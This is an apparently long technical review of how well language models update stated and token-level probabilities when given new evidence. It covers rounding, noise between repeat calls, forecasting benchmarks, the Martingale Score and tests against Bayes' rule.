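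Unclear sentences explain the small models' unchanged answers less well. These models' rates of 20% and 29% are well above 11%. Unclear evidence should also produce more unchanged answers for weakeners, but Qwen3-8B showed the opposite.

### Two calls with the same question

When Jhang repeated the calls for 20 items, two single estimates for the same question differed by an average of 9.6 points for the local Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. Differences this large can hide a real change or be mistaken for one.

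Asking for five estimates didn't solve the problem. Repeat calls with no new evidence then differed by 7.7, 9.5 and 2.0 points, while the evidence moved the estimates less. OLMo-2-7B's average movement was only 6.3 points, less than the typical gap between repeat calls, so it is not surprising that about 40% of its movements went the wrong way. For gpt-6.1-sol, the evidence moved the average by 22.8 points, more than ten times the gap between repeat calls.

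Noise probably explains many of the reversals seen with a single estimate too. Across the 15 configurations, 45% to 77% of these reversals were no larger than ten points. In 54% to 84% of them, the probability after the strengthening sentence was at least as high as after the weakening one. Suppose a model's estimate is 80% at first, 75% after the strengthening sentence and 40% after the weakening one. The drop from 80% to 75% counts as a reversal, but the two posteriors are in the right order, and the prior may have come out high by chance on that call.

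Other reversals look like real disagreements about the sentence. On a few items, including one about a skateboarder braking and one about photographing a spider, 12 or 13 of the 15 configurations moved against the label, which suggests that the labels are doubtful. In another item, children watch a soda bottle "launched into the air". The sentence was meant to strengthen the claim, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's probability fell from 90% to 5%. Jhang thinks the model interpreted the scene as a homemade rocket launch, whereas most people would picture a child throwing the bottle.

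Hearsay produced some of the largest swings. Gemma 4 26B gave 80% to a claim about two college football players. When a weakening sentence stated as fact that the players were 10 years old, its answer dropped to 0%. When the prompt said only that someone had said so, the answer rose to 100%, as if the model had dismissed the rumor and given the original scene more weight. Discounting the rumor would explain a smaller drop, but not a rise. Reversals like this were more common with hearsay than with stated facts in all seven configurations in the earlier table.

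Asking only for the direction of an update avoids comparing two noisy probabilities. Jhang cites an accuracy of 92.6% for GPT-4o when it classifies sentences from this dataset as strengthening or weakening. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model for separate probabilities, which were in the correct order only 75% to 77% of the time. A model they trained to give finer probabilities reached 86.0%, and 88.9% when they also trained it on the direction of such updates.

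So GPT-4o can often identify which way a sentence should move a probability, even when the probabilities it gives in two separate calls don't show that change. Rounding may be one reason. But judging the direction is also easier than placing two probabilities on the same scale in separate calls, so some gap would exist even if models never rounded.

### What the averaging costs

Averaging five estimates made most models respond less to the evidence. Movement fell by 13.7 points in OLMo-2-7B, or about two thirds, by 7.9 points in the local Qwen3-8B, or 43%, and by 2.5 points in gpt-6.1-sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only one of the 15 configurations with no measured drop.

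The next table compares three ways to summarize five estimates: the weighted average, the estimate with the most weight, and the unweighted average. The figures are average movements in points.

| Model | One estimate | Top-weighted of five | Weighted average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 18.6 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 19.3 | 15.3 | 11.7 |
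| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 25.9 | 24.6 | 23.6 |

In 14 of the 15 configurations, the top-weighted estimate moved the most and the plain average the least. On the Apple store item, Gemma 4 26B gave the most weight to 15%, but it also put weight on 35% and 55%, for the possibility that the woman had brought her own laptop in for repair. Compared with the model's prior, the top-weighted estimate fell by 60 points and the weighted average by 17 points, while the plain average rose by 17 points. The same pair of replies therefore counts as a large update, a modest update or an update in the opposite direction, depending on which estimate the researcher uses.

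The loss of movement in gpt-oss-120b seems to come from averaging, since its top-weighted estimate moved about as far as its single answer. OLMo-2-7B lost most of its movement however Jhang read the estimates. It also had trouble with the format, and fewer than three in ten of its replies gave weights that added up to roughly 1. Jhang compared the readings only after seeing the main results, so the comparison is a guide for further tests. The top-weighted estimate is also a single number, which a model can round just as it rounds a direct answer.

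Evidence can change the spread of the five estimates as well as their average. In gpt-6.1-sol, the weighted standard deviation was 9.2 points before the evidence. It fell by 1.6 points after a plainly stated sentence and rose by 0.7 points when the same sentence was hearsay. The other four configurations that ran inside command-line tools showed the same pattern, as did four of the eight that ran through online services without such tools. The two local models did not. One would expect a narrower spread from a model that has become surer of its estimate, and a single stated probability cannot show this. However, the changes are small, and this analysis also came after the main results.

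### Reasoning and the choice of digits

If rounding hides updates, more of them might show up when a model reasons before giving a number. Jhang compared several formats on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, two small OpenAI models whose token probabilities are available. Each format covered 30 items and 150 questions. The ordering score is the chance that a strengthening sentence moves the number further up than a weakening one, with ties counted as half.

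The comparison also measured how open the choice of number was. At the point where a model writes its first number, the digit entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where each p is the probability of one possible token. It is zero if the model is certain to write one number, and 1 bit if two numbers are equally likely. An 80:20 choice between two numbers gives 0.72 bits.

| Format | Ordering score, GPT-4o mini | Ordering score, GPT-4.1 mini | Digit entropy, GPT-4o mini | Digit entropy, GPT-4.1 mini |
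|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 0.906 | 0.863 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| A few sentences of reasoning, then one probability | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Five weighted estimates, averaged with the weights | 0.855 | 0.863 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| Five estimates without weights | 0.907 | 0.912 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

Both models got their highest ordering score with reasoning, and GPT-4.1 mini improved considerably. The digit entropy stayed below 1 bit, so these models could follow the direction of the evidence better while still choosing among very few numbers. With only 30 items, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

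Digit entropy is hard to compare across formats because a model may determine its number earlier in the reply. GPT-4.1 mini often wrote its five weighted estimates in prose and then copied them into the final list, where the next digit was almost certain. Jhang excluded the nearly certain cases, so the figure of 0.72 is based on only 25 of the 150 replies.

The entropy also can't show whether a model has updated when the number it writes stays the same. Suppose a model would write 90 with probability 0.8 and 85 with probability 0.2 before seeing the evidence, and 90 with probability 0.8 and 95 with probability 0.2 afterwards. Its most likely answer is still 90 and its entropy is still 0.72 bits, but its average answer has risen from 89 to 91. To find such updates, researchers would have to compare the model's average answers before and after the evidence on items where the written number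 stayed the same.

The format of the reply can also change how far the probability moves, even when the model and the evidence stay the same. When Jhang asked GPT-4o mini to give the same five weighted estimates in JSON (a data format) with no other text, the average movement fell from 13.2 to 6.7 points. The same request barely changed GPT-4.1 mini's movement.

### The right size of an update

Jhang's dataset gives only the direction of an update, so judging its size requires claims with known outcomes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses results from published biology experiments. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells, and half of the hypotheses are true. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, and the researchers record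 the probability it gives the hypothesis after each one.

Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's log-odds with how much more often such hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. Every model's slope was below 1. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large in log-odds. It was 0.89 for a version of the same model that the researchers had trained with a reward based on the Brier score. The slopes for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were between these two values.

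Rounding could produce part of this apparent overreaction. The models that wrote out their probabilities used fewer than 100 distinct values in 13,056 reports. Suppose that calibrated beliefs are spread evenly over the range that rounds to 90%, and that each rises by 1.5 percentage points. Those that started above 91% now round to 95%, and their claims are true 93.25% of the time. The rest still round to 90%, and their claims are true 90.75% of the time. The two groups' rates of true claims differ by 0.34 in log-odds, but their stated probabilities differ by 0.75, so the slope would be 0.46 even though every belief had moved by the right amount.

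Rounding can't be the whole explanation, though. Igoe and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-30B that outputs its probability as a number on a continuous scale, and its slope was only 0.41. The version that wrote its probabilities as text had a slope of 0.89, even though it used far fewer values.

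## Forecasts after news and after reasoning: updates that look too small or too predictable

Nobody knows exactly how far a news story should move a model's forecast about a real event, so some researchers compare the model's change with that of human forecasters. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* and concluded that models respond far too little to news.

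Their test, EvolveCast, uses yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. One question asks whether the US Senate will weaken or eliminate the filibuster before January 3, 2029. To find relevant news, the researchers took user comments on the questions, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the article most similar to it. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

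Each model forecast every question twice. One prompt gave the question's date, and the other gave a short excerpt from an article and the article's date. The model rated the event from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), and the researchers converted the rating to a probability. They compared the change between the model's two probabilities with the change in the community forecast over the same period.

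The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three had extra training in reasoning, and the other three were their ordinary counterparts. The researchers labeled each change "up", "down" or "still". The label for the model's change matched the label for the community's in 22% to 35% of cases, whereas random guessing would match in 33%. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two changes was 15 to 16 percentage points.

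### Whether the updates were too small

The size of that gap doesn't show that the models updated too little. If the community forecast rises by 10 points, a model whose forecast doesn't change and a model whose forecast rises by 20 points have the same error.

Better evidence comes from a version of the test without probabilities, in which the model read the news and answered "Up", "Down" or "Still". The two larger reasoning models strongly favored "Still". Rounding can't explain this caution, because the answers contained no numbers. Their agreement with the community also rose, from 35% to 47% for one model and from 34% to 49% for the other.

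But "Still" may have been a reasonable answer, because the community's change reflects everything its members learned between the two dates, while the model saw part of one article. Yuan and colleagues partly tested this objection by giving the reasoning models every news item they had collected for the question. Agreement with the community fell for the two larger models, from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30% with ratings. It also fell for both with "Up", "Down" or "Still" answers, in one case from 49% to 44%. Missing news may therefore not be the main problem, but small models may handle long prompts badly, and the extra items included only what the search had found.

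Rounding is a serious problem for the version with ratings, because a scale from 1 to 10 has steps of about ten percentage points. Suppose a model's belief follows the community's exactly and moves by three percentage points each time. If beliefs are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the rating changes in 30% of cases. The model would then score 30% for direction, within the range that Yuan and colleagues found, even though its beliefs always moved correctly. The paper doesn't report the overall share of unchanged ratings or which ratings the models used most, so the effect of rounding on its results is unknown.

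The researchers also put the community forecast on a different scale from the model's. They converted a community probability P to

h = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P)

This conversion leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. A rise from 90% to 95% becomes 1.6 points, and a rise from 10% to 20% becomes 12 points. The model's rating was not converted, so comparing the sizes of the two updates mixes two scales. The paper also defines P as the community's probability for the correct outcome, whereas the model rates the event itself. Taken literally, this definition would reverse the direction of the community's updates on every question that resolved to No.

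Two small models chose "Still" more often than the community's movements would suggest, but the published numbers don't establish that the models' probabilities moved too little.

Larger models sometimes change their forecasts too much in response to news. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5 and three other models 150 questions, with and without up to ten news snippets. Asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, one model answered No with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that called such an increase likely, it answered Yes with 65% confidence. If each confidence figure is the probability the model gave to its answer, its probability that tariffs would exceed 150% rose from 15% to 65%, which would require evidence with a likelihood ratio above 10. Tariffs did not exceed 150% by the deadline. Karkar and Chopra chose such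 cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often models overreact.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found more caution when models saw both news sources and prediction-market prices. For events that later happened, most models gave less extreme probabilities than the market, though GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to it. Because this comparison covers only events that happened, a general tendency to favor No would look the same as caution.

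### A test that needs no human reference

A forecaster's own revisions can show that she updates too little, without any comparison with other people. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes a forecaster who knows her best new estimate but reports a compromise between it and her previous forecast. If her estimate rises from 50% to 70% and she says 60%, her next revision will probably be upward too.

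A Bayesian expects her revisions to average zero, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Suppose an observer puts the chance of rain at 60%, and a phone call will move her to either 80% or 40%. She must consider the two results equally likely, because if she thought 80% was more likely, her current probability should already be above 60%.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test. For many questions, they record a prior and a posterior, and fit the line

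posterior − prior = a + M × prior + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score:

M = Cov(update, prior) / Var(prior)

Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and Var is the variance. A Bayesian's updates average zero at every value of the prior. Multiplying them by that prior still gives an average of zero, so the covariance and the slope are both zero.

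A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. He et al. call this entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% rises, on average, three percentage points more than one that starts at 50%. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move back from the extremes.

However, a positive slope can also arise when initial forecasts are too close to 50%. Under the martingale property, a Bayesian expects her own updates to average zero, but across many questions they actually do so only if her priors are calibrated. Suppose a model initially gives 60% to claims that are true 70% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 30% of the time. Sound reasoning should raise the first group of forecasts and lower the second, which would produce a positive slope even though the model was correcting a mistake.

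### Positive slopes during reasoning

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks: forecasting events from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, considering opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judging whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They had a system prompt telling them to defend their existing belief, one telling them to think critically, or no system prompt.

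With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, area and prompt. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper reviews. The critical-thinking prompt barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 with no prompt to 0.072. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

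The three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning all came from paper reviews where the model was prompted to argue only for its existing belief, an instruction that should have raised the slope.

Setups with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. This suggests that the slope measures something that harms accuracy, but the comparison is between different setups, so it can't show that entrenchment caused the errors.

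In this experiment, the probabilities came from GPT-4o, not from the models doing the reasoning. GPT-4o read the reasoning as a judge and assigned a probability before the first step and after each later one. It was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The slope therefore describes how the reasoning changed GPT-4o's probabilities, which may differ from how it changed those of the model that wrote it.

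The judge also received all the steps in one prompt, so the conclusion could have influenced its earlier numbers. Suppose the true beliefs follow Bayes' rule, with a standard deviation of 20 points for the priors and 10 points for the updates. If the judge's first number is a fifth of the way from the true prior to the final belief, the measured slope is 0.04, about the average for forecasts. Other models and two human evaluators gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but they followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't rule out this influence.

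### What noise, rounding and ceilings do to the slope

Random error in the measured prior has the opposite effect. If the measured prior is five points too high, the update looks five points too low. High priors then seem to fall and low ones seem to rise, even when the underlying beliefs follow Bayes' rule.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If errors at different steps are independent, a Bayesian's measured slope is

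−(error variance) / (variance of the measured priors)

The slope therefore equals minus the share of the priors' variance that comes from error. Errors in the posterior make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

The table applies this formula to measured priors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The noise figures come from the average gaps between repeat calls in Jhang's experiment. If the errors follow a bell curve, dividing the average gap by 1.13 gives the standard deviation for one call.

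| Source of error in the prior | Standard deviation of the error | Measured slope for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 5 | 1.4 points | −0.005 |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 2.9 points | −0.02 |
| Repeat-call noise, gpt-6.1-sol | 2.0 points | −0.01 |
| Repeat-call noise, Qwen3-8B | 8.5 points | −0.18 |

Even these small figures for rounding are probably too large. The formula treats rounding as independent noise, but a rounding error depends on the belief being rounded. When beliefs are spread evenly between the boundaries, the effects of these errors on the slope largely cancel.

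Noise like Qwen3-8B's can reverse the sign of the measured slope. If the true slope is 0.10 and error makes up 18% of the variance in the priors, the measured slope is 0.82 × 0.10 − 0.18, or about −0.10, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that an entrenched model was overreacting.

The limits at 0% and 100% can also make entrenchment look weaker than it is. Suppose a model always moves its probability further from 50% by a fifth of the existing distance, so that 60% becomes 62% and 80% becomes 86%. The slope of the change against the prior is then 0.20. But priors of 0% and 100% can't move any further from 50%, so with equal numbers of priors at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, the measured slope drops to 0.06.

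Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and random noise and ceilings would have reduced them. Rounding could raise the slope only if it were uneven, for instance if the judge rounded final probabilities toward 0 and 100 more than initial ones. It is more plausible that the priors were too cautious or that the conclusion influenced the judge.

### Correcting for noise

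Akke and colleagues demonstrated the bias with a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly. After they added noise to its recorded beliefs, its slope was −0.035 instead of zero.

Their correction uses a third measurement, the belief one step before the prior:

corrected M = Cov(update, earlier belief) / Cov(prior, earlier belief)

The error in the earlier belief doesn't appear in the later update, so it no longer creates a false link between them. The simulated agent's corrected slope was 0.002, with an interval that included zero. The method needs at least three consecutive measurements with independent errors. It would not correct the results of a judge whose early numbers already reflect the conclusion.

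They applied this correction to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that were choosing chemistry and biology experiments. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed combinations of ingredients or other options and then saw the results. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read that model's reasoning and estimated how likely each option was to belong to the best combination. The corrected slopes were negative at every step, so the models seemed to overreact to new data.

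A second test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a Bayesian, the average squared movement equals the average fall in p(1 − p). In the rain example, the observer starts at 60%, where p(1 − p) is 0.24. The call moves the observer to 80% or 40%, where p(1 − p) is 0.16 or 0.24, an average of 0.20. The average fall is therefore 0.04, which equals the squared movement of 0.2². The five models' beliefs moved more than this rule allows, even after a correction for noise. They moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones.

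This second test is also sensitive to noise, which adds twice the error variance to the squared movement at each step. Repeat-call noise of 8.5 points would add as much apparent movement as a real update of 12 points.

The overreaction doesn't contradict the positive slopes in the study by He and colleagues, because the models in that study reasoned without new evidence, while the models choosing experiments received new results every round. A model could move further toward its initial view while reasoning and still overweight new data.

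### Forecasts at several points in time

When models update over several steps, the apparent size of the update depends heavily on the evidence. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, asked seven models 40 questions with four levels of information, from none to a full briefing. Another model wrote the briefings. When the writer knew the outcome but was told not to reveal it, the average probability of the true outcome rose from 52% to 69%. When the writer didn't know the outcome, the average rose to only 57%.

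The forecasting models and questions were the same, so showing that models respond too little requires a separate measure of how strong the evidence was. When the outcome was hidden from the writer, forecasts moved an average of about 1.6 points per level, much less than one five-point rounding step. Jenkins and Cardei could measure such a small change because they averaged three replies for each forecast and then averaged over many questions.

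They also measured each model's speed of improvement by fitting a line to its four forecasts. If the forecasts never move away from the truth, the slope of this line can't exceed 0.4 × (1 − the starting probability of the true outcome). That limit is 20 percentage points per level for a model that starts at 50%, and 4 for one that starts at 90%. Ranking models by their raw slopes would therefore penalize those that made good forecasts before reading anything.

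Averaging replies kept the noise low, with error making up an estimated 4.1% of the variance in the starting forecasts. Jenkins and Cardei regressed the total change toward the truth on the starting forecast, and correcting for that error moved the slope only from −0.58 to −0.56.

Two larger studies followed forecasts as real events unfolded. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search dated news and forecast 230 Polymarket events at several points in each event's life. Their version of the Brier score, where lower is better, sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it can exceed 1. Between the first and last thirds of an event's life, the models' average score improved by 0.064, to 0.606, and the market's improved by 0.159, to 0.438. From one forecast to the next, the models' score improved by an average of 0.071 when a lot of new evidence had appeared and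 0.007 when little had.

The models improved about 40% as much as the market. They may have reacted too weakly, or they may have missed information that traders had.

The same experiment roughly tests whether models lose evidence by restarting from an earlier rounded forecast. In one version, each model carried a notebook with its previous assessment, evidence and open questions to the next date. The average score improved from 0.671 to 0.612, almost as much as without the notebook. Restarting therefore caused little visible loss, although a notebook that records the evidence prevents such loss better than a bare number would.

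Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared ten models' forecasts with prices on the prediction market Kalshi at five points in the life of each of 150 markets. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% better than the market's near the opening and 83% worse near the close. By then, all ten models were much less accurate than the market.

Rounding to multiples of 5% has much too small an effect to explain a Brier score 83% worse than the market's. Suppose the market gives 98% to events that happen 98% of the time. Its average Brier score is 0.0196. A model that gives those events 95% scores 0.0205, only about 5% worse. To score 83% worse, its forecasts would have to differ from the market's by about 13 percentage points.

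These averages don't show how often a model repeats its previous number. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks two forecasting agents that record a probability several times during their research, and the individual sequences show that some models can make very small revisions. One gave a 98% chance that a price would reach $188 in a particular week, then lowered it to 58%, 47% and 45%. The other gave a 4% chance that someone would say "leprechaun" in a television episode, then raised it to 94% and 95%, and the word was spoken.

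Five of these seven probabilities are not multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest five would barely affect the jump from 4% to 94%, but it would erase the last revision in both sequences.

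## Token probabilities as the alternative reading: comparisons and a test against Bayes' rule

A token-level probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can show an update too small to change a written number. But it may not measure the same thing as the written number, and researchers disagree about which better predicts whether a model is right.

The best-known early comparison favored the written numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models trained on human feedback, using questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. Each model wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers compared this written probability with the model's probability of producing the answer. Many providers didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the second probability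 by drawing ten answers and counting how many agreed with the most common one.

These are the results on TriviaQA. The last two columns give the area under a curve like the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better.

| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, stated | Area, ten samples | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
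| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated probabilities had a lower ECE than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but sampling was better at separating right answers from wrong ones for three of the five models in the table. Each sampling estimate is a share of ten replies, so it moves in steps of ten percentage points, which is coarser than most stated probabilities. The study therefore provides little evidence about the fine-grained probabilities in a model's output layer.

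### The same answers with a different winner

Kim and Kang read those probabilities directly. The same answers had much higher token scores after the prompt that had produced them than after a bare question (0.73 on average, against 0.15). Across 20 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.568 for token confidence after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. The AUROC of token confidence was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations.

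Under ECE, the better measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, mostly for arithmetic reasons. Token scores were usually below the model's accuracy after the bare question and always above it after the original prompt. If a model gets 30% of its answers right, an average score of 0.15 is 15 points too low and one of 0.73 is 43 points too high. If it gets 70% right, the same scores are 55 points too low and 3 points too high. The low scores therefore look better calibrated on hard questions and the high ones on easy questions, even if neither set has become more informative.

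AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a general rise in the scores can't explain its improvement. Most of that improvement appeared when Kim and Kang added an instruction to reply with only a short guess, probably because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence. Without the instruction, the probability of "David Fincher" depends partly on the chance that the model skips an opening such as "The director was". That chance varies from question to question and has little to do with who directed the film.

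Stated confidence depends on wording too. When Kim and Kang gave the models correct TriviaQA answers to rate, the models stated 11.4 points more confidence in the dataset's standard form of an answer than in another accepted form. Kim and Kang also supplied pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The models stated the same probability for both answers in 46% of pairs, and a lower probability for the correct answer in 22%.

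The difficulty of the test also matters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared stated confidence with token confidence in five small open models, using five benchmarks and five versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models' accuracy was only 16% to 29%. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence. Token confidence had the lower ECE in all five models. On the four easier benchmarks, the kind of confidence with the lower ECE varied.

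A model that habitually writes high numbers would produce this pattern, because such numbers are about right on easy tests and far too high on hard ones. Stated numbers may also be hard to collect. With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure in only 0.2% of its replies about movie reviews.

### Which token, and when

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which mostly avoids the problem of alternative phrasings. Researchers still have to decide how to treat the probability on other tokens. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.06, the other answer letters 0.02 in total, and words such as "The" or "Let" the remaining 0.92. Its raw confidence in B is 6%. If the researcher counts only the answer letters, that confidence becomes 0.06/0.08, or 75%.

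Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the ECE with both the raw and the adjusted probability for 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. The ECE differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when they used one consistent rule to identify the model's answer. In the most extreme case, the ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the adjusted one.

The timing of the reading matters most when a model reasons before it answers. A reading at the first token, before the reasoning, misses whatever the model works out. A reading at the final answer may come too late to show the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to answer A in 60 of 100 attempts and B in the other 40. Once it has written that the evidence points to A, the letter A may have a probability of 0.99, and the same may be true of B in the other attempts, so the uncertainty appears only when we compare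 attempts.

New evidence could then raise the share of attempts ending in A from 60% to 75% while the final token's probability stayed at 0.99 every time. A researcher who looked only at that probability would conclude that the evidence had no effect. Token probabilities can therefore hide an update as a rounded number can, although for a different reason.

### Updates measured without a written number

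*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tests updating with token probabilities alone. GPT-4o wrote the test material in ten categories, each with at least five options, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening lines of conversation. In an item about novelists, the opening line mentions a discussion of literary styles. The options include Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker likes to read "social observers". The researchers obtain each quantity in a separate run:

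| Quantity | What the model reads after the opening line | Text whose probability the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | "My favourite author is" | "Jane Austen." |
| Likelihood | "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading" | "social observers." |
| Posterior | "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is" | "Jane Austen." |

They do the same for Shakespeare. When a text has several tokens, they multiply the tokens' probabilities. Because they compare two authors at a time, they don't have to list every author the speaker might name.

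For each pair of options they calculate two updates:

expected update = ln [P(evidence | option 1) / P(evidence | option 2)]

observed update = ln [P(option 1 | evidence) / P(option 2 | evidence)] − ln [P(option 1) / P(option 2)]

The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in log-odds. Bayes' rule requires them to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them across all 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and opening lines:

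BCC = Corr(expected update, observed update)

This example uses made-up probabilities for the novelist item. Before the evidence, the model gives "Jane Austen" a probability of 0.02 and "William Shakespeare" 0.04, so the odds are 1 to 2. It gives "social observers" a probability of four in a million after Austen's name and one in a million after Shakespeare's. The likelihood ratio is 4 and the expected update is ln(4), or 1.39. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 2 to 1 in Austen's favor. If these were the only two authors, her probability would rise from 33% to 67%.

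In Llama 3.1 8B, observed updates rose by an average of only 0.457 for each unit of expected update. At that rate, the observed update would be 0.63 and the new odds about 0.94 to 1. Austen's probability would rise to 49%, leaving Shakespeare slightly ahead.

Imran and colleagues tested five families of models. The table gives the smaller model's result first.

| Family | Parameters, in billions | BCC | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the expected direction |
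|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.2 and 12 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

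Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely. Across all the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But a high BCC doesn't mean that updates are the right size. A model whose updates were always half as large as they should be would score a perfect 1. This error would show up in the slope, which was below 1 in every model.

No model wrote a probability in this experiment, so rounding can't have made the updates small. Small updates in other experiments may therefore have causes besides rounding.

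### How much the small slopes prove

Part of the shortfall comes from scatter. A fitted slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the observed updates' spread to the expected updates' spread. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation is 0.739, so the slope would be only 0.739 even if the spreads were equal. The slope is lower still because the observed updates varied about 62% as much as the expected ones.

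The expected updates may also be too large, because the likelihoods measure the probability of an exact string of words, and some of the evidence strings are long sentences. If each of 30 tokens were 5% more probable after Austen's name than after Shakespeare's, merely because the style suited the name, the likelihood ratio would reach 4.3. A sensible reader wouldn't treat such a sentence as strong evidence about the speaker's favorite author. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the evidence text was less probable, and they suspect the improbable evidence sentences explain at least some of the under-updating.

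They tested only base models, which continue text but aren't trained to follow instructions, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current chat models. The results also don't contradict the overreaction that Igoe and colleagues found with biology experiments. Igoe and colleagues compared updates with how often hypotheses were true, whereas the BCC compares a model's updates with its own likelihoods.

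### When the chances are in the prompt

Token probabilities can be far from the right value even when the prompt contains everything needed to calculate it. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The chance of red is 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%.

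The researchers tested 12 models on 165,000 problems about colored objects, and on smaller sets of word problems and random numbers. They told the chat models to match their output to the numbers in the prompt. On the color problems, GPT-4o's probabilities were off by about 28 percentage points on average. Always giving 70% to the more numerous color would have been off by about 11 points, and no model did better.

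One defense of the models is that "red" is the best single guess, since a person who had to bet on one color would choose red every time. This could explain why a model favors the more numerous color, but not why word order affects its answer. When a prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini put most of the probability on purple in all 100 test cases, although white was more numerous in half of them. When white came first, the model usually favored the more numerous color.

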